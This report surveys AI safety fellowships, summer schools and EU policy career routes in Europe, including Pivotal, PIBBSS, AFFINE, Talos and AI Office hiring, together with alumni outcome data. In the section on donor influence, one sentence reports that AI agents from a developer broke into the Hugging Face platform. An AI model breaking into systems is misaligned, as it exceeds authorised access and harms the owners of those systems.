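CHERI began as a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland, according to EA Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)*. Its last Swiss fellowship ran for eight weeks in Geneva, from 3 July to 27 August 2023. CHERI particularly wanted people interested in governance, because it had close connections with policy organisations, but also welcomed technical projects (CHERI, 2023). Fellows could work on any global catastrophic risk, including pandemics, so not all of them worked on AI.

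The next spring CHERI renamed itself Pivotal Research and announced that its 2024 fellowship would take place at LISA, the shared AI safety office in London. The fellowship offered nine weeks of full-time work, a £5,000 stipend, help with travel and accommodation, and free weekday meals (Pivotal Research, 2024). Applicants submitted a preliminary research proposal, and a research manager helped those accepted improve it and find a mentor. Pivotal was most excited about applicants with little experience and a deep interest in AI safety, so when the fellowship moved to London, the continent lost a programme that was open to beginners.

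When a commenter asked about the move, Pivotal said the main reason was that few people in Switzerland worked on catastrophic risks. In London, and at LISA in particular, fellows would be among people doing similar work. Pivotal had also concluded that a fellowship alone is a poor way to build a new hub, because it lasts only a season and most fellows then leave. It largely accepted the commenter's point that the fellowship would be less distinctive in London, which already had other programmes, while mainland Europe had few.

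### PIBBSS in Prague

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), which now also uses the name Principles of Intelligence, pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, philosophy and law with mentors who work on AI alignment. Most fellows have a doctorate or are well on the way to one. They have research experience but are new to AI safety, so a second-year student who has just finished an ML4Good bootcamp would be unlikely to get in.

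The first PIBBSS fellowship ran for 12 weeks in summer 2022, with 20 fellows and 14 mentors, and paid $3,000 a month. Fellows spent the six weeks beforehand in a reading group on AI risk. They also attended retreats near Oxford and Prague and could work from a shared office in Prague. PIBBSS later judged that at least six to ten fellows had made interesting progress, but that they had turned too little of it into something others could read. The organisers suspected that academic habits were partly to blame, because some fellows waited until they had a formal paper when a forum post would have been quicker. Fellows with little research experience also struggled, and the organisers became less willing to accept such applicants.

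The organisers changed the format in 2023. *Retrospective* (Nora and Dusan, 2024) describes how 18 fellows worked remotely from mid-June and then spent six weeks together at Fixed Point, an office in Prague, with accommodation provided. There were 11 mentors. A handful of fellows had no mentor, which the organisers allowed only if they liked the idea and had good evidence that the fellow could work alone. Two people ran the programme, splitting about one and a half full-time jobs between them.

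The projects reflected the fellows' backgrounds. Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of army ants, tested experimentally whether a group of language models develops abilities that a single, more powerful model lacks. Ninell Oldenburg built a simulated community in which artificial agents work out the rules by watching who follows or breaks them. Martín Soto looked for a decision-making algorithm with a particular set of desirable properties. He found one with many of them and worked out which properties conflict.

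### One project, from question to paper

Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, joined the 2023 cohort. He asked whether tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, could make AI developers more careful. Part of his answer was strict liability, which makes developers pay for the harm their systems cause even if they took reasonable care. This works badly for the worst disasters because no company or insurer could afford to pay for them, so Weil also proposed punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's loss.

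Suppose a company wants to release a system with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million, but the company could never pay more than a fraction of the trillion, so it has little financial reason to care. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a small accident that somebody could sue over. If courts add $1 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, the company faces an expected cost of $10 million when it decides whether to release the system. A court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, which is probably the hardest part of the proposal.

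Fellows on every project wrote three reports. The first contained their research question, a plan, an explanation of how the work might reduce risk, and a "pre-mortem", in which they imagined that the project had failed and asked why. They wrote the second report halfway through and the third at the end, then presented their work at an online symposium that attracted about 170 visitors. Nora and Dusan believe the reports increased the quantity and quality of what fellows finished.

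The weeks in Prague seem to have been useful for writing. One fellow reported in an anonymous survey that they wrote most of a paper of more than 70 pages there. Weil's paper was the only one of the 18 fellows' projects that the organisers marked as published in their 2024 review. But Weil already knew how to write a legal paper. He needed an introduction to AI risk, people to argue with and a free summer, while a master's student would have needed much more.

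### What the cohorts produced

PIBBSS is the only one of these programmes with a usable public record of its research, and that record covers three summers.

| Cohort | Fellows | Where they worked | Results reported by the organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | Mostly remote, with an optional office in Prague | Interesting progress by at least 6–10 fellows, but too little written work; 3–5 lasting collaborations |
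| 2023 | 18 | Remote, then six weeks in Prague | One paper marked as published; one fellow submitted no written work |
| 2024 | 12 | Three months in London | One full paper, one extended abstract accepted at a conference, at least two forum posts, and further papers in preparation |

The conference was AAMAS, which covers systems of interacting AI agents. Aron Vallinder's abstract there was about whether language models learn to cooperate over many generations. Magdalena Wache wrote the full paper, which was about how to describe cause and effect when one description of a system is more detailed than another.

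Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into thousands of "features", each ideally corresponding to one recognisable idea. Researchers often study these features one at a time, as if they were independent. Clarke found that some appear together far more often than they would by chance, so studying them separately could miss part of what the model is doing.

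PIBBSS's *Retrospective* describes the 2024 work as closer to publication than the previous year's. It quotes a mentor who placed one interpretability paper at about the 70th percentile for its field, a respectable result for a first summer in the subject. Six of the eight mentors who answered rated the outcome at least seven out of ten.

This doesn't show that London was better for research than Prague, because other things changed too. The 2024 fellows were more senior than the 2023 fellows, who had averaged about three more years of research experience than the first cohort. The programme also had a new full-time director and a residency twice as long. PIBBSS listed better cohesion within the London cohort among the things to improve, and regretted cancelling the closing retreat for lack of money.

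### Why did they leave?

Being close to mentors was probably not the main reason. Pivotal Research said that access to mentors wasn't a big concern, because it expected most meetings to take place online wherever the fellows were. Some of its current mentors work at Redwood Research in California, and a fellow in London is no more likely to meet them in person than one in Geneva.

Having other researchers nearby seems to have mattered more. Pivotal mentioned that BlueDot Impact, Apollo Research and part of the MATS fellowship worked from the same office. PIBBSS gave a similar reason for its move, along with the convenience of an office that serves meals. It also used the location to organise extra events with London researchers, which some fellows valued highly. A Swiss or Czech programme could invite the same people to give a talk, but it would have to pay for their travel and they would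 leave the next day.

A shortage of money doesn't explain Pivotal's move to London. Open Philanthropy, its main funder, had given two grants totalling $286,500 for the Swiss fellowship. *Pivotal Research Summer Research Fellowship 2024* records a grant of CHF 354,860, or about $396,000, for the first summer in London alone. The grants may have covered different numbers of fellows, but the funder clearly hadn't lost interest. PIBBSS was short of money in 2024, and sharing an office may have saved it some work, but London is an expensive place to house people for three months.

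Neither organisation mentioned employment law or visas. For fellows from the EU, these should, if anything, have been reasons to stay.

It is harder to judge what applicants want because nobody seems to have published a survey on it. PIBBSS's 2024 fellows preferred LISA to working at home or in an office with no alignment researchers, but they had already chosen to come to London, and PIBBSS doesn't report asking them to compare it with Prague. Competition could also play a part. MATS (2026) pays $5,000 a month and prefers its fellows to work in Berkeley or, for some research areas, in London. A continental programme that wants the same people has to persuade them to turn down that offer.

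PIBBSS's latest plans suggest that a fellowship doesn't need to be in a hub, at least for a season. Its summer 2026 cohort was in London, but its first winter fellowship will be in Cape Town from November (PIBBSS, 2026). About 20 fellows will get $3,000 a month, accommodation, weekday meals and a return flight. If a fellowship works in Cape Town, one could presumably work in Prague again. The organisers haven't explained their choice, but they may see more benefit in reaching a new region.

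### A month in a Czech chateau

AFFINE, an ambitious recent programme, brought 30 people to a chateau at Hostačov, in the Czech countryside, from 28 April to 28 May 2026. One of its founders, Mateusz Bagiński, was a PIBBSS fellow in 2024. He and his colleagues think the field spends too much effort on problems solvable in a few months, and too little on how to align a system far more intelligent than people. They therefore told participants not to aim for results.

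Participants taught each other for much of the month. An app let them list the topics they felt able to explain and book sessions with each other. Mentors gave talks, workshops and individual advice. At first, participants found it hard to believe that nobody was judging their output, and kept trying to guess what the organisers wanted. AFFINE says this improved once the staff stated the purpose plainly. It now wants fewer scheduled sessions and more time at the whiteboard.

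AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) reports a budget of $179,520 for the month, covered by a private donor. That comes to about $6,000 for each of the 30 participants, or $200 a day, which is close to the daily cost of an ML4Good bootcamp. A month later, participants gave AFFINE 9.1 out of 10 for whether they would recommend it, and said they were still in touch with about seven people they had met there. The organisers don't say how many participants responded.

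Johannes C. Mayer, who later became one of the mentors, criticised the plan before the seminar. He thought that reading and learning mathematics could become ways to avoid the alignment problem, because a textbook at least makes the next step clear. He wanted the organisers to say which mental skills a researcher needs and how they would teach them. Bagiński replied that the month was for understanding the problem, and that the skills would come mainly in an 11-month fellowship for about ten of the participants. He didn't expect most people to acquire them even then.

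The longer fellowship had no funding when the seminar was announced, and AFFINE still described it as a plan afterwards. The full version would bring the total budget to about $1.6 million. A minimal version would have needed only about $60,000 on top of the seminar, but it would have housed a few fellows at CEEALAR, the residential centre in Blackpool. Participants have had an introduction to the problem, but any supervised research that follows may well happen in England.

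The seminar still drew what Bagiński and Roberts called an influx of applications, after which they added an online version (*Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*). People will evidently travel to rural Czechia for a month if the programme appeals to them, which weakens the argument that applicants insist on London.

### Summer schools and a cheap office

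Prague also has the Human-Aligned AI Summer School, whose sixth edition took place from 13 to 16 July 2026. It is for doctoral students, machine-learning researchers and talented students who already understand how current models work. Human-Aligned AI Summer School (2026) advertised four days of lectures, workshops and panels, with an emphasis on teaching ways of thinking about alignment rather than presenting new results. Topics included how the classic arguments for AI risk have held up against a decade of evidence and how companies shape a model's behaviour after its initial training.

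Human-Aligned AI Summer School (2025) still had room for more participants in late June. Its speakers included people from Google DeepMind, KU Leuven and the Czech Technical University, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic by video, and Jan Kulveit of the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) at Charles University. ACS studies interactions among many AI systems and people. Kulveit was also a mentor at AFFINE, and PIBBSS names ACS among the places where its former fellows have worked. ACS gives Prague a small permanent base of researchers that the visiting programmes can draw on.

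A five-day machine-learning school in Kraków chose safety and reliability as its theme for 2026. *Call for Participation* (Kargın, 2026) lists speakers on privacy, causal inference and explaining a model's decisions. These are established academic subjects, so the Prague school would better suit someone worried about losing control of advanced AI.

Organisers in Serbia planned an office in Belgrade where visiting AI safety researchers could work, a cheaper project than a fellowship. They modelled it on CEEALAR. *AI Safety Serbia Hub* argues that Serbia's visa rules make it a good meeting place, since Western visitors can stay for three months in every six and Russian and Chinese citizens can stay longer than in most other countries. But *AI Safety Hub Serbia soft launch* counted only about three local people who wanted a career in safety research and three more who wanted one in policy. An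 office also doesn't give newcomers a supervisor, so it is more useful to people who already know what to work on.

If a new residency opened in Germany, France or the Netherlands in 2025 or 2026, it has attracted little public notice. The main choices for someone in Europe this year were therefore these:

| Programme | Place in 2026 | Length | Places | Support | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal Research | London | 9 weeks, with up to 6 months' extension | About 25 | £6,000–8,000, plus £2,000 for housing | Research |
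| PIBBSS | Cape Town, from November | About 3 months | About 20 | $3,000 a month, housing, flight | Research |
| PIBBSS mathematics residency | London | 6 weeks | No figure | $6,000–15,000 | Research |
| AFFINE | Hostačov, Czechia | 1 month | 30 | Housing and food | Teaching |
| Human-Aligned AI Summer School | Prague | 4 days | No figure | No figure | Teaching |
| Kargın's summer school | Kraków | 5 days | No figure | No figure | Teaching |

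None of these programmes seems to publish how many people apply for each place, so applicants can't easily tell how good their chances are.

### University laboratories

A doctorate is the obvious choice for newcomers who want several years of supervision on the continent. One example is a doctorate within AlignAI, a European consortium. Its doctoral students could attend A2S2, a summer school in Copenhagen that two universities and a psychiatric hospital first organised in 2026. Participants pay a fee and can earn university credits. According to A2S2, the sessions cover alignment failures, robust training and how the later stages of training affect a language model, and include a case study on people using ChatGPT as a psychotherapist.

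The theme that year was mental health, and "alignment" here mostly means making a system behave well towards its users. This overlaps with what most of the programmes above mean by AI safety, but a student who wants to study whether advanced models deceive their developers would have to find a supervisor willing to take on that question. A doctoral student does get years to develop an idea, compared with nine weeks for a Pivotal fellow.

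Undergraduates have fewer options, because most residencies want more experience. The *Summer Undergraduate Research Fellowship 2025* at INSAIT, an AI institute in Sofia, is open to students from any country. Fellows join a faculty member's existing project and may co-author a paper submitted to a major conference. The research covers AI in general, so a student's project might have no bearing on safety. The student would still learn how to run an experiment and write it up, which a four-day school is too short to teach.

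## How do fellowships lead to AI policy jobs in the EU institutions?

Fellowships mostly lead to these jobs indirectly. The Talos Fellowship, the main programme of this kind, pays newcomers to work for a few months at a think tank or an international organisation. Fellows who then want a job at the European Commission or the European Parliament have to apply under the same rules as everyone else. Those rules exclude nearly everyone without an EU passport, and the institutions often ask for more experience than a fellowship can give.

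### Ways into the institutions

A recent graduate usually starts with a traineeship. The Commission's Blue Book scheme takes around 1,000 people twice a year for five months and pays about €1,538 a month (European Commission, 2026). The Parliament's Schuman traineeship also lasts five months, with advertised pay of €1,536 a month in Brussels (European Parliament, 2024).

Neither scheme is specifically about AI, so a trainee could spend the five months on another policy area, such as fisheries. It is also hard to do both. According to the University of Oulu's *International Schuman Traineeship Opportunities at the European Parliament* (2026), applicants must not have already completed a long traineeship at an EU institution, which probably rules out anyone who has done a Blue Book traineeship. Applications for Schuman traineeships starting in March close on 31 October.

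The next step is often a contract post. Contract agents are fixed-term staff, and most can work for the Commission for six years at most. Temporary agents also have fixed terms but tend to do more specialised or senior work. Permanent officials normally have to pass a competition first. A national ministry can also lend a civil servant to the Commission as a seconded national expert. The ministry keeps paying the salary, so this route suits people who already work for a government.

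In the Parliament, members choose their own assistants, so contacts and party loyalties matter more. The political groups also hire policy advisers. In autumn 2025 the centre-right EPP Group, the largest in the Parliament, advertised for an *Expert on Artificial Intelligence* on the same type of contract the AI Office uses for its specialists.

Think tanks are outside the EU institutions and set their own hiring requirements. Someone without much experience can learn EU policy at a think tank and meet the officials who work on it, which is why Talos relies on think tanks.

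### Nationality and languages

The AI Office hires only EU citizens for its contract posts. Applicants must know one official EU language thoroughly and a second well enough to do the job. English counts as an official language, so a German who speaks good English meets the language requirement, but an Irish applicant who speaks only English does not.

The traineeships are slightly more open, since both the Commission and the Parliament keep a limited number of places for people from outside the EU. For the new vocational strand, EU nationals need upper-intermediate English, French or German and a basic knowledge of another official language, according to Europass' *Blue Book traineeships now open to VET graduates*.

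Britain, Switzerland and Norway are outside the EU, so a Swiss member of the student group in Zürich or a Norwegian in Bergen could complete an introductory course, a bootcamp and a fellowship and still be unable to apply to the AI Office. For this reason, Talos strongly prefers EU citizens.

Nationality may also matter among qualified candidates. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told the news site Transformer that he knew of no fixed requirement to balance the 27 nationalities, but thought there was an unspoken political wish to do so. The European Commission's *Policy Officer in DG RTD* (2026), an advert for an AI post in the research department, refers to a list of under-represented member states, so this wish may be partly explicit.

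### How the AI Office hires

The latest call for staff, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), closed on 8 September. It covers about 40 contract posts in 2027, if the EU's budget allows. Each contract lasts one year at first and can be extended to six years in total.

Applicants register in a database that EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office, uses for contract staff. They then fill in a separate form for the AI Office. When a post becomes vacant, the AI Office searches the forms for the best matches and may invite those applicants to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Passing the test does not guarantee an offer.

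The office wants technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The technology specialists include people who test models for dangerous abilities or study how to keep them under control, as well as social scientists and forecasters. A think tank researcher who isn't an engineer could plausibly fit some of these descriptions.

Experience requirements are a greater obstacle for people who have just finished a fellowship. The call sets no minimum number of years for technology specialists, but lawyers need at least two years of relevant work with a master's degree, or three with a bachelor's. *The AI Office is hiring*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists a master's degree and at least a year in a technical job for the first round of technology specialists in March 2024. When the office advertised for policy officers that December, it asked for three years in EU digital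 policy, of which a six-month placement would cover a sixth.

The pay is good by most standards but not by those of AI companies. In 2024, a specialist with two years' experience who moved to Brussels with a partner would have taken home about €4,180 a month. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, attributes the office's difficulties to low pay, the citizenship rule and a hiring process that takes several months. Some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

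The office had just over 125 staff then and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) puts the total in July 2026 at 145, of whom 38 worked on AI safety. So the office had grown by about 20, either because it hired fewer people than it planned or because others left. Filling all 40 of the new posts would increase its staff by more than a quarter.

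### From the EU Tech Policy Fellowship to Talos

Talos is the new name of the EU Tech Policy Fellowship. Training for Good, a charity Cillian Crosson founded in 2021, opened applications for the first fellowship the following spring. In *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship*, the charity argued that many good candidates in effective altruism never applied for technology policy jobs because they lacked contacts, confidence or practice at applying.

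In December 2023 Training for Good advertised for an executive director to turn its EU Tech Policy Fellowship into a separate organisation, the Talos Institute. In *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, David Conrad, then the organisation's talent lead, writes that Training for Good became Talos Network and the EU Tech Policy Fellowship became the Talos Fellowship. The charity's other half became Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI.

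The fellowship has become longer and much larger. The table draws on the first announcement, *Apply now for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship 2023*, *Applications for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship* from 2024, and the call for spring 2026.

| Edition | Reading course | Time in Brussels | Placement | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 weeks | 1 week | About 3 months | About 10 planned |
| 2023 | 6 weeks | 2 separate weeks | About 5 months | No figure |
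| 2024 | 8 weeks | 7 days | 4–6 months, €2,000 a month | More than 30 expected, in two cohorts |
| Spring 2026 | 8 weeks | 7 days | 4–6 months, paid | About 50 a year |

The figure for the size of the first cohort comes from a grant record in Longterm Wiki's *8-month programme helping ambitious graduates to launch EU policy careers*, so it is the number of participants Training for Good planned for rather than the number who took part.

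### What a fellow does

For the spring 2026 cohort, Talos Network accepted applications in September and October 2025. Applicants needed an undergraduate degree in any subject, though Talos particularly wanted people with a background in machine learning or public policy. They filled in a form, and those shortlisted did a 90-minute test task and a half-hour automated interview. Talos staff then interviewed the best of them before making offers. Think tanks could hold their own interviews before accepting a fellow.

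The online course ran from 28 January to 18 March. It began with how AI might develop and what could go wrong, then compared regulation in the EU, the United States and China. Later weeks covered Europe's wider digital laws, its computing infrastructure, national security and the economy, so the course focused more on Europe than Deep Dive, the ENAIS policy course, does. Each fellow wrote a policy brief for publication.

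The fellows then spent a week in Brussels, where they attended talks, did role-playing exercises and could meet people who work on AI policy. Fellows also hear from outside experts throughout the programme, and Mason-Williams, in *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, mentions speakers from the Open Markets Institute and the research organisation RAND. Talos Network's *Support Talos AI Policy Placements*, a fundraising post from November 2025, lists Commission and Parliament officials among past speakers and guests at the Brussels week. Fellows can meet some officials early, but this gives them no advantage in the formal selection.

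Placements ran from April to October. Talos pays for them, as the Centre for Future Generations, a host, confirms in *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*. A think tank therefore gets an extra researcher for four to six months at little cost. Talos budgets €20,000 for a six-month placement, or about €3,300 a month. It does not say how much of this goes to the fellow, but it is probably more than the €2,000 a month fellows received in 2024.

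Fellows whom no host accepts for a placement can still do the course and the Brussels week. Conrad mentions 40 to 50 fellows a year and 17 think-tank placements, which might mean that fewer than half are placed, but he doesn't say whether the 17 is an annual figure.

Talos Network names 13 placement hosts in its fundraising post, including the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), The Future Society, SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and OECD.AI, the AI policy arm of an intergovernmental organisation. None of the 13 is an EU institution, so the post's phrase "a European institution" has to mean an organisation that works on European policy.

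### Where the fellows go

Talos has released running totals instead of results for each cohort.

| Date | Fellows so far | What Talos or Training for Good reported |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | About 30 | A "significant number" had moved into AI governance in Europe |
| Around the start of 2025 | 66 | Many at the AI Office and leading Brussels think tanks |
| November 2025 | 83 | 58 (70%) had moved into relevant roles |

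Talos counted the 58 itself. It describes their work in one place as contributing to "advanced AI policy and safety" and in another as AI safety. Their employers include the Commission, CEPS, more than a dozen other think tanks and the British government's AI Security Institute, so the 70% includes people who work outside the EU institutions. Talos has not given the share who found jobs in the institutions, which could be much lower.

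It is also unclear how long after the fellowship Talos counted people, and whether a placement counts as a role. The total of 83 probably stops at the spring 2025 cohort, whose placements would have ended only weeks or months before the post appeared. If, at the extreme, Talos counted all 17 of the newest fellows only because of their placements, that would leave 41 of the earlier 66, or 62%. The share in lasting jobs could be lower still if Talos also counted earlier fellows who have since left the field.

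In a 2025 survey by 80,000 Hours, AI safety organisations ranked Talos as their second-best source of policy talent worldwide, which Talos regards as independent support. The ranking is good evidence that employers in the field like Talos fellows, but it doesn't measure how many of them found work, and the Commission doesn't recruit by reputation in quite the same way.

A fuller evaluation is overdue. Training for Good expected to publish an external one in early 2024. In autumn 2025, Talos Network issued a *Request for Proposals* for consultants to spend about three months evaluating its impact to date and improving its data collection. Neither evaluation seems to be public yet.

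Individual careers are hard to trace from the totals. Conrad says that many alumni work at the AI Office but names none. Transformer names three early recruits to the office's safety unit, all with established careers. Jan Brauner, the unit's first member, came from the University of Oxford and RAND. Simon Möller had worked at Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz at Britain's AI Security Institute. The article doesn't connect any of them with a fellowship. On this evidence, technical specialists can go directly to the AI Office, while a policy graduate is more likely to spend a few years at a think tank first.

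### Other programmes

Talos planned to start a Policy Leaders Programme in 2026 for people with at least ten years' experience. It budgets €50,000 for each 12-month senior placement. Host organisations had told Talos that they lacked senior people more than junior ones, which fits the adverts from the AI Office. But Talos admits that nobody has tested whether experienced fellows achieve more.

Europeans can also apply to the AI Policy Fellowship at IAPS, an American think tank. Opportunities for Everyone's *The 2026 Fully Funded IAPS AI Policy Fellowship* describes three months of supervised work, in Washington or remotely, with a $15,000 stipend. Fellows get weekly coaching and help with their projects. The fellowship would suit someone who wants to do policy research, but its two weeks of introductions in Washington are less useful for finding a job in Brussels.

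ML4Good's governance bootcamps and Deep Dive teach some of the same material as Talos, but neither includes a placement, so Talos has little direct competition in Brussels. Talos moved to two cohorts a year in 2024, so rejected applicants can try again within months. They can also apply for an ordinary traineeship in the meantime.

### Do the donors gain influence?

The American foundation Coefficient Giving has provided most of Talos's money. The concern is that one wealthy donor can shape public policy, even without giving anyone instructions, by choosing who gets the training and contacts to work on it. If a programme selects people who already worry about advanced AI and teaches them which risks matter most, the institutions will gradually hire more people with those priorities.

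There is also a possible financial conflict, because the foundation's donor Dustin Moskovitz has invested in Anthropic, whose models the AI Office supervises. There is no public evidence that this has affected any fellow's work, but a critic could reasonably object that a regulator's future staff should not depend on an investor in a company it regulates.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, funds the fellowship and hosts fellows. Its *Talos Network* (2026) records a grant of $129,000. FLI also lobbies on the AI Act and runs the website that advertised the AI Office's first vacancies. It gives money to Tarbell, which publishes Transformer, a news site that has quoted FLI's head of EU policy on the need for more staff. FLI and Transformer disclose these connections, but a reader who finds a think tank, a fellowship and a news site in agreement may not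 realise that they share a funder.

Few critics seem to have attacked Talos by name, and the clearest account of how its funding can limit placements comes from its own fundraising. Talos says that governments and think tanks can be sensitive about who pays their external fellows, and that some cannot accept staff funded by a single American donor. In November 2025 it asked other donors for €200,000, mainly for government placements. It thought funding was probably the biggest obstacle to new kinds of placement, but it was still testing whether European institutions mind where the money comes from.

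Talos has struggled to find other donors. Conrad's appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund raised nothing. The FLI grant is under 5% of the €2.5 million that Talos expected to spend in 2026, and FLI is American too. Talos hoped that small donations would help it approach large European foundations.

Talos can fairly reply that its donors don't pay anyone at the AI Office. A fellow who gets a job there goes through the same selection as other applicants, becomes a Commission employee and must follow the Commission's rules on conflicts of interest. This answers the concern about direct control by donors, but not the concern about who gets the chance to compete for these jobs. The reply would be weaker if Talos began placing fellows inside government, because a private organisation would then be paying people who work on public policy. Having several donors would make those fellows less dependent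 on any one of them, but their pay would still come from private sources.

The case for accepting the help is that the institutions need more expertise than they have. The AI safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report based on Politico. The Commission then chose Matthieu Delescluse to lead it, a career official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. In September 2026, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* reported that eight think tanks had asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, about four times the safety unit's present size.

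Siddhi Pal of the technology think tank interface told Transformer that few Europeans have the necessary AI skills, and that those who do often prefer other cities or higher American salaries. If the AI Office avoids hiring people from privately funded programmes, it may have to rely more on former employees of the companies it supervises, who could also have conflicts of interest.

Fellowships can meet only part of this need. Talos mainly trains people at the start of policy careers, while the AI Office has struggled most to find technical experts and leaders. More staff would also not close gaps in the law. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). It was unclear whether the office could do much about it, because the AI Act generally exempts tests that developers carry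 out before releasing a model.

The EU could pay for a similar fellowship itself. That would largely remove the objection to private donors, and €20,000 for a six-month placement is a small sum for the Commission. Until the EU does, Talos could at least publish who paid for each placement and where the fellow went next.

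## Where do alumni end up?

Roughly 70 to 80% of fellowship alumni seem to work in AI safety afterwards. The best figure for a beginners' course is about a third after two years. The fellowship figures come from quick or self-reported counts, and the main studies don't report which countries the alumni work in.

### The published figures

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has the largest dataset. Christopher Clay went through 647 LinkedIn profiles of participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including Talos, Pivotal and PIBBSS.

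AI Safety Camp commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which dates from around the start of 2024. Arb surveyed alumni of all the camps and searched for publications by people from three of them. BlueDot Impact followed up with everyone it had offered a place on its 2022 course. MATS contacted 18 fellows about five months after an extension of its programme in spring 2024.

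| Programme and cohort | People counted | Method | Time since the programme | Share working in AI safety | Country of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talos, cohorts up to 2025 | 83 | Talos's own count | Weeks to about 3 years | 70% | |
| Nine fellowships, including Talos, Pivotal and PIBBSS | 647 | Clay's search of LinkedIn | Varies, and includes current fellows | About 80% | |
| AI Safety Camp, all editions | 24 of about 249 | Arb Research's survey | Varies | 71%, including side projects | |
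| AI Safety Camp, 2020–22 | 101 | Arb Research's search for publications | About 1½ to 3½ years | | |
| First two French bootcamps | 36 | Organisers' own count | Up to about a year | 44% "highly involved" | |
| BlueDot course, 2022 | 342 | Search of online profiles, plus a survey | About 2 years | 36%, roughly full-time | |
| MATS extension, spring 2024 | 18 | Survey and interviews | About 5 months | 61% full-time, and 22% doing some safety work | |

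The last column is empty because none of these counts includes a breakdown by country.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Surveys miss most of the alumni who have drifted away. Only 24 of AI Safety Camp's 249 alumni (about 10%) answered Arb's survey, and 17 of them worked in AI safety or had a side project in it. The true share could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the other 225 alumni did, to 97%, if all of them did. It is surely somewhere in the middle, but the survey alone can't narrow it down much.

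MATS (2026) warns that its survey of 123 alumni is heavily skewed towards the engaged and successful. Readers need response rates to judge this kind of bias, but few programmes publish them. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 talent programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) and found only two that give a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

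Searching online profiles avoids this problem, but Clay could only find people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. He found 31 from PIBBSS, which had 50 fellows in its first three summers alone. People who have left the field have less reason to keep the fellowship on their profile, so those he missed are probably less likely to work in AI safety than those he found. His dataset also includes people who were still on a fellowship at the time, which would raise the share further if he counted them as working in AI safety.

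The definitions also vary. BlueDot counted people who worked on AI safety roughly full-time, while Arb accepted side projects. The French organisers' "highly involved" was also loosely defined. Clay had no formal definition and told a commenter that he had been "eyeballing it a bit". He extracted the data with AI tools, then judged by hand who was in the field. He asks readers to treat the 80% as a rough indication, which seems right.

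Jobs at the companies building the most advanced models are especially hard to classify. Clay estimated that about 30 of the fellows, or 4.5%, worked at such companies outside the safety teams. Some people in the field would count this as a loss, or worse, because they think the work adds to the danger. The analysis of MATS's survey has a more basic problem, because its figures are hard to reconcile. For the most recent cohort in its table, 94% of the 18 respondents worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier laboratory. Both figures can be right only if nearly every respondent fits both categories, and the accompanying text gives a lower range for safety organisations, of 50 to 80% or more.

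Several programmes can also claim the same person. Of the people in Clay's dataset, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. The share was 32% for Talos, 26% for PIBBSS and 25% for Pivotal. He found nine people who had done both MATS and AI Safety Camp. The true overlap is probably larger, because people are less likely to list a short or less competitive programme on LinkedIn. If someone takes an AIS Collab course, goes to an ML4Good bootcamp, joins an AI Safety Camp team and finishes at MATS, all four could count them as a success, and adding up the programmes' totals would then count one new researcher four times.

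### What does ML4Good's list of employers tell us?

When ML4Good advertised its spring 2026 bootcamps, it listed six places where alumni had taken roles, including the European Commission, CeSIA and MATS. For the autumn camps, it replaced the Center for Human-Compatible AI on the list with the Future of Life Institute and wrote more carefully that "some of our alumni" had gone to these organisations.

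These are good employers, and the list is useful to applicants who wonder whether a bootcamp can lead anywhere. But it doesn't give a placement rate, because it leaves out how many alumni were hired and out of how many. ML4Good had more than 300 alumni by August 2025, and seven of them could account for all seven organisations, so the list would be accurate whether 2% or nearly all of them had found such roles.

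The total number of alumni also keeps changing. CeSIA says ML4Good trains 250 students a year, but the nine camps reported for 2025 would have trained only about 180. If ML4Good filled the camps it has announced since then, it may now have around 500 alumni. With each new cohort, the alumni working at the listed employers become a smaller share of the total, unless the number hired grows too.

The list also doesn't distinguish between kinds of role. A role at the European Commission could be a five-month traineeship or a six-year contract. MATS is a fellowship, so an alumnus who went there may still have been looking for a job afterwards. Since ML4Good now recruits experienced professionals, what people were doing before they attended matters more. An engineer who already worked on AI safety part-time shouldn't count in the same way as one who had never considered it.

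ML4Good's impact assessment is a better guide to how its alumni fare than this list or the adverts. In a comment on Thomas-Walters's audit, ML4Good staff said her post had prompted them to publish the assessment, which they had previously used only for a funding application. They said it includes the response rate of their alumni survey, an attempt to extrapolate to non-respondents, and the full cost per outcome. They had also chosen the outcomes before sending the survey. The assessment has no comparison group, though they hope to add one for the next cohort.

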